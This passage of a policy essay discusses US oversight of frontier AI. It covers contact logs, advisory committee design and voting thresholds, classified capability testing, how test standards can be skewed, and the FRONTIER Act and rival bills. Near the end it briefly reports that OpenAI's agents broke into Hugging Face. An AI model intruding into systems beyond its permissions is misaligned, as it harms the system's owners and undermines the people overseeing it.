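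Officials can take facts from a company by phone. If the company also makes a recommendation, they would note it in a contact log, like the one the FCC keeps, and ask the company to file it with the advisory committee so that others can answer it. Facts and recommendations overlap, since a company may mention that a test takes three weeks because it wants the test dropped. But if the log records that claim, someone who has run the same test in three days can object.

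The log can leave out details that would help an attacker, as long as it sets a date for releasing them. Without a date, an agency can keep them secret indefinitely by doing nothing. The details would become public after six months unless a named official signed a new reason for withholding them.

Companies may tell officials less if every call must be publicly disclosed. The risk is small when a company wants something from the government, and companies kept lobbying the FCC under its disclosure rule. It is greater when a developer is deciding whether to volunteer an embarrassing failure, because it gains little by calling. Keeping such reports confidential for a time helps, but legally requiring developers to report failures would help more.

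The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Congress has not passed, would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over the model. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Larger developers would also have to summarize the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, so officials would know that such models exist. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

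Members of the public and a developer's employees could use the same confidential channel. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, notes that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job after reporting an incident. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. That slightly overstates the problem, since employees could report incidents through the confidential channel, but the missing protection is a serious gap.

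### Advice on rules

For advice on rules, the agency would charter a committee. A 15-member committee might consist of:

- five developers, including at least one small company and one that releases open-weight models;
- four organizations that would use the models or suffer if someone misused them, such as a hospital group and a bank;
- three independent technical experts;
- three public-interest groups.

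Developers would sit as representatives. Every member would publish a statement of shares, grants, free computing power, paid work and jobs held in the past two years. Members who work for a non-profit would also list its main donors. The federal disclosure forms that some members file could not replace this statement, because they are usually confidential.

The public-interest groups would need paid staff to keep up with the companies. One full-time analyst for each of the three groups, at an assumed $200,000 a year, would cost $600,000 a year, more than the average committee's entire cost in 2015. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and a similar fee could pay for the analysts. Someone outside the agency's AI team should choose the groups, because groups chosen by that team may hesitate to criticize it.

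An agency can also set up a committee as cover for a decision it has already made. To make this harder, officials would publish their draft before the committee discusses it, with a list of the questions they still consider open. When they issued the final rule, they would explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each recommendation. These explanations would be voluntary unless Congress required them.

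Officials can write plausible reasons for almost any decision, but outsiders could compare those reasons with the contact log. If the agency rejected a recommendation for a reason that first appeared in a developer's phone call, the committee would at least know which developer's argument it had to answer.

### A voting example

The published ties matter as much as the labels on the seats. Suppose the committee needs 10 of its 15 votes to recommend anything, and all five developers oppose mandatory testing. The other ten members can still recommend it, but if one of them sides with the developers, the recommendation falls one vote short.

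The deciding vote might come from a professor who holds an expert seat and whose laboratory gets half its budget from one developer. Developers formally hold a third of the committee's seats, but with the professor's vote they can block any proposal on this question.

The chance of finding such an ally can be high even if each member is unlikely to be one. If each of the other ten members independently sides with the developers with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The table also gives the chance of blocking under lower voting thresholds.

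| Votes needed to recommend | Allies developers need to block | Chance of blocking if *p* = 5% | Chance of blocking if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 65% |
| 9 | 2 | 9% | 26% |
| 8 | 3 | 1% | 7% |

These figures assume that members vote independently. If several members depend on the same developer for money, they may vote together, which would make the lower thresholds less safe than they look. A lower threshold also makes it easier for developers to pass their own proposals, because with a threshold of eight votes they need three allies instead of five.

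A better protection would be for the agency to treat anyone who gets more than a tenth of their income or research budget from developers as holding one of the developers' five seats. The agency could also publish a nine-to-six vote with both sides' reasons. It is free to adopt a proposal that nine members supported, so a blocking vote would matter less if it were public.

If the rule requires ten votes however many members attend, an absent supporter has the same effect as an opponent. A volunteer from a small charity is more likely to miss a meeting than an executive whose company pays for the trip, which is another reason to fund the public-interest seats.

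The professor may be honest and have good reasons to oppose mandatory testing, and the committee should hear those reasons. But the agency and the public should know about the laboratory's funding when they weigh the vote.

### Classified capabilities

A public committee can't see the questions officials use to test whether a model can break into a power grid. Government testers would work on those tests with three to five outside experts who hold security clearances. The developer would provide the model and answer questions about it, but would leave before the group judged the results.

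If these experts gave joint advice, they would probably count as an advisory committee. The agency would then charter the group, close its sessions and publish a short unclassified result within six months. The result could state that the model crossed the threshold, that the developer added safeguards and that the model passed a second test, without revealing any test question.

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but five more people, reading in the same secure rooms and taking no copies, would add little to the risk. Under the terms reported in August, officials from several agencies already examine each model, and the government logs everyone's access. Companies may worry more about trade secrets reaching a competitor, so the experts should agree not to work for any frontier developer for a year afterwards.

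Finding experts with no financial tie to a developer will be harder. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, suggests recruiting independent assessors from former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff of the world's AI safety institutes. Some of the engineers will still own shares in their old employers and would have to sell them first.

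The agency can also draw on the scarce knowledge of people with financial ties to developers without giving all of them a vote. An engineer who still owns shares in a developer could explain how a safeguard works and answer questions, then leave with the developer's representatives before the experts reach a judgment. A professor with small grants from several developers could help judge one company's model, but probably should not judge a threshold that all of those companies want raised.

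### Technical standards

A testing standard covers matters such as which tools a model may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as success. These seemingly technical choices can settle a policy question without anyone noticing. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. It will almost certainly fail if it gets one attempt, but it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

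A developer that wanted its model to pass a test could argue for fewer attack attempts without mentioning the threshold. Open working groups are the best protection, because security researchers can explain how many attempts a real attacker would make. Open-weight developers can also help, because anyone can download their models and rerun a proposed test instead of trusting the people who designed it.

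The working group would only propose the standard, and the Commerce Department's testing centre would adopt it. The centre would decide how to measure a capability, and the agency that makes the rule would decide how much of it is too dangerous. King argues for a similar separation, in which Congress funds the centre to develop shared test methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

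A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would put a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of becoming law. A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a White House adviser to redirect the centre informally, but much would still depend on who ran it.

### The August framework under this design

Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework, the same deadline that Legis1 gives for defining covered models, and they dated the text 31 July. If they had followed the design above and taken just as long to write their draft, the schedule might have looked like this:

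| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| Start logging calls with developers | 2 June | 0 |
| Choose committee members, consult GSA and collect statements of ties | 2–23 June | 0 |
| Announce the committee, wait seven days and file its charter | 23–30 June | 0 |
| Give seven days' notice and hold a first meeting on the main open questions | 30 June–7 July | 0 |
| Have cleared experts check the classified benchmark | July | 0 |
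| Publish the unclassified draft and announce a second meeting | 31 July | 0 |
| Take public comments while the committee meets and votes | 31 July–21 August | 21 |
| Revise the text and publish it with reasons | 21–31 August | 10 |

The design adds 31 days. Most steps add no time because officials could carry them out while writing. Only the two seven-day waits are legal minimums, and the other periods are estimates. Three weeks is fast for choosing 15 people. The experts would already need to hold clearances, because new ones can take months. If officials had not chosen the committee until the end of July, they could still have filed a charter and held a meeting before 21 August.

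Because the framework was voluntary, officials could have offered companies the draft terms from 31 July and replaced them a month later. The consultation would then not have caused any model to go unreviewed, even if a developer had released one while officials were reading comments. Officials could also have met the original deadline by finishing a rough draft by the end of June and taking comments in July.

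The design would have let outsiders question the exclusion of open-weight models, which open-weight developers would have discussed with officials on 7 July. It might also have produced clearer terms. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that some people in the industry felt the 4 August meeting gave them little guidance on how the framework would work.

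Wider consultation could have made the framework better or worse. A committee might have kept the exclusion, or added so many conditions that companies stopped volunteering. But Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the documents "textbook public records", would not have had to file a FOIA request to read them.

A bill in Congress offers a comparison from the same two months. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. As King recounts, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its limits on state AI laws. The sponsors narrowed those limits and cut the rest of the draft to cover only frontier safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the original draft "net-negative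 as written", but he described the new version as the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, announced that version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The sponsors published a draft, took criticism from all sides and rewrote it in about seven weeks, slightly less time than the White House took to write seven pages in private. A bill is easier to publish than a security procedure, and this one still has to pass, but it shows that publishing a draft does not have to take long.

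The sponsors' openness did not stop companies from lobbying. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law the same week in June, while its chief executive was meeting congressional leaders. Anyone could read the blueprint and compare it with the bill, but the public could not do the same with anything the chief executive added in the meetings.

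### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The bill would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whereas Trump's order lets the director of the NSA decide which models are covered. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, licences for outside assessors and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The bill would require the Under Secretary to invite public comment on these rules, but would not require officials to log private contacts before they publish a proposal.

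The bill covers any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including open-weight models, which reporters said the August framework exempted. It lists the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

The assessors, called independent verification organizations, are the bill's main protection against relying on a developer's word. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The organization would see unredacted records and judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, it would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them.

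To get a licence, an assessor would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry. GAO would report on the assessors' independence every year. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. It does not exempt these panels from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so any with outside members would probably need charters and balanced membership.

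The bill's weak point is that each developer would choose its own assessor. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid one with a reputation for being strict. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the bill for favouring verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so they would be accountable mainly through the threat of losing their licences. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by assigning assessors to developers, but the bill does not provide for that.

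It would also leave the public with few ways to check. Companies would publish redacted reports within 30 days and explain each type of redaction. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, but researchers and rival companies could not. The bill would exempt the assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from FOIA, so outsiders could not obtain the redacted parts through a FOIA lawsuit.

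The bill sets no fixed date for publishing delayed information. If a developer gave a new model only to selected partners, under confidentiality terms adopted for security reasons, it could send its transparency report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it until the model was more widely available. If the model never became more widely available, the developer would never have to publish the report.

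According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order, defend it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and send it to Congress. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. If the bill had been law in June 2026, officials who thought Anthropic's models posed such a risk could not have used export controls to take them off the market.

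A civilian agency is not automatically open or independent, however. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June directive. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the commerce secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need, and attributes this to a drafting oddity. Whether or not this was intended, senators would lose the chance to question the candidate in public about shares, past employers and plans.

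King finds two other gaps. A company could spend far more than $10 billion on AI but escape the strictest rules because it had little revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the summary, the main targets are laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, treats California's choices in implementing its law as important for AI governance well beyond the state. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but they would need to persuade only one regulator to weaken it.

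In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Speaker had also referred it to the science committee. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote that month and, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing models. If Congress does not pass the bill before the term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

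### Rival plans

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill sponsored by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put testing in the Energy Department. A developer whose systems crossed a threshold of computing power would have to submit them for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would largely solve the problem of companies that refuse to take part. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure buildings and many scientists with clearances. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

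*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)* also relies on government rather than hired assessors. Within six months, agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels, modeled on those used for nuclear sites and disease laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at large banks and nuclear plants. An on-site examiner learns of problems earlier than an assessor who reports twice a year, but may also come to share the staff's views through daily contact. Kwak's research on cultural capture suggests that the government should move such examiners between companies every year or two.

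In November three members of the House released another plan, an outline for AI safety legislation that is not yet a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Fewer formalities or more

There is a good case for requiring fewer formalities than the design above does. Charters, log entries and statements of ties take time to prepare, which burdens a company with 20 employees more than one with 5,000. Officials who have to record every call may make fewer calls and understand the technology less as a result. An administration can also use the formalities to make a one-sided decision look fair, by filling a balanced-looking committee with people who agree with it and then citing the committee's approval.

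Ball's proposal would avoid much of the consultation. The government would authorize several competing private oversight bodies, and developers that chose to join one would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Officials would supervise these bodies instead of negotiating over each model. Ball argues that a central regulator could not adapt fast enough to developers who update their models almost weekly. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

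But such bodies would probably fall outside both the Act and FOIA, and developers would have a reason to join the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on officials who can tell whether an oversight body is doing its job. Those officials would still need facts from developers and independent advice on what the facts meant.

The Great American AI Act is better evidence for a lighter design. Its sponsors got useful criticism by publishing a draft and giving people time to read it, without a charter, committee or funded seats. An agency that can manage only one reform should probably publish its drafts. A contact log is the next cheapest reform, and would show who had influenced a draft before publication. A full committee makes most sense for rules that will last for years, or where the people at risk are unlikely to send in comments on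 their own.

People who want more formality reply that officials and companies will drop any optional safeguard. In September, ARI (2026) and other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory government standards, independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

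The same argument applies to officials. The White House could have published a draft of its framework but chose not to. An administration that prefers private talks will not adopt a contact log or explain its decisions just because someone has designed a good procedure. Congress would have to require both, which it could do by adding a few lines to the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors could start by requiring officials to publish, with each proposed rule, a list of every meeting with a developer about it.
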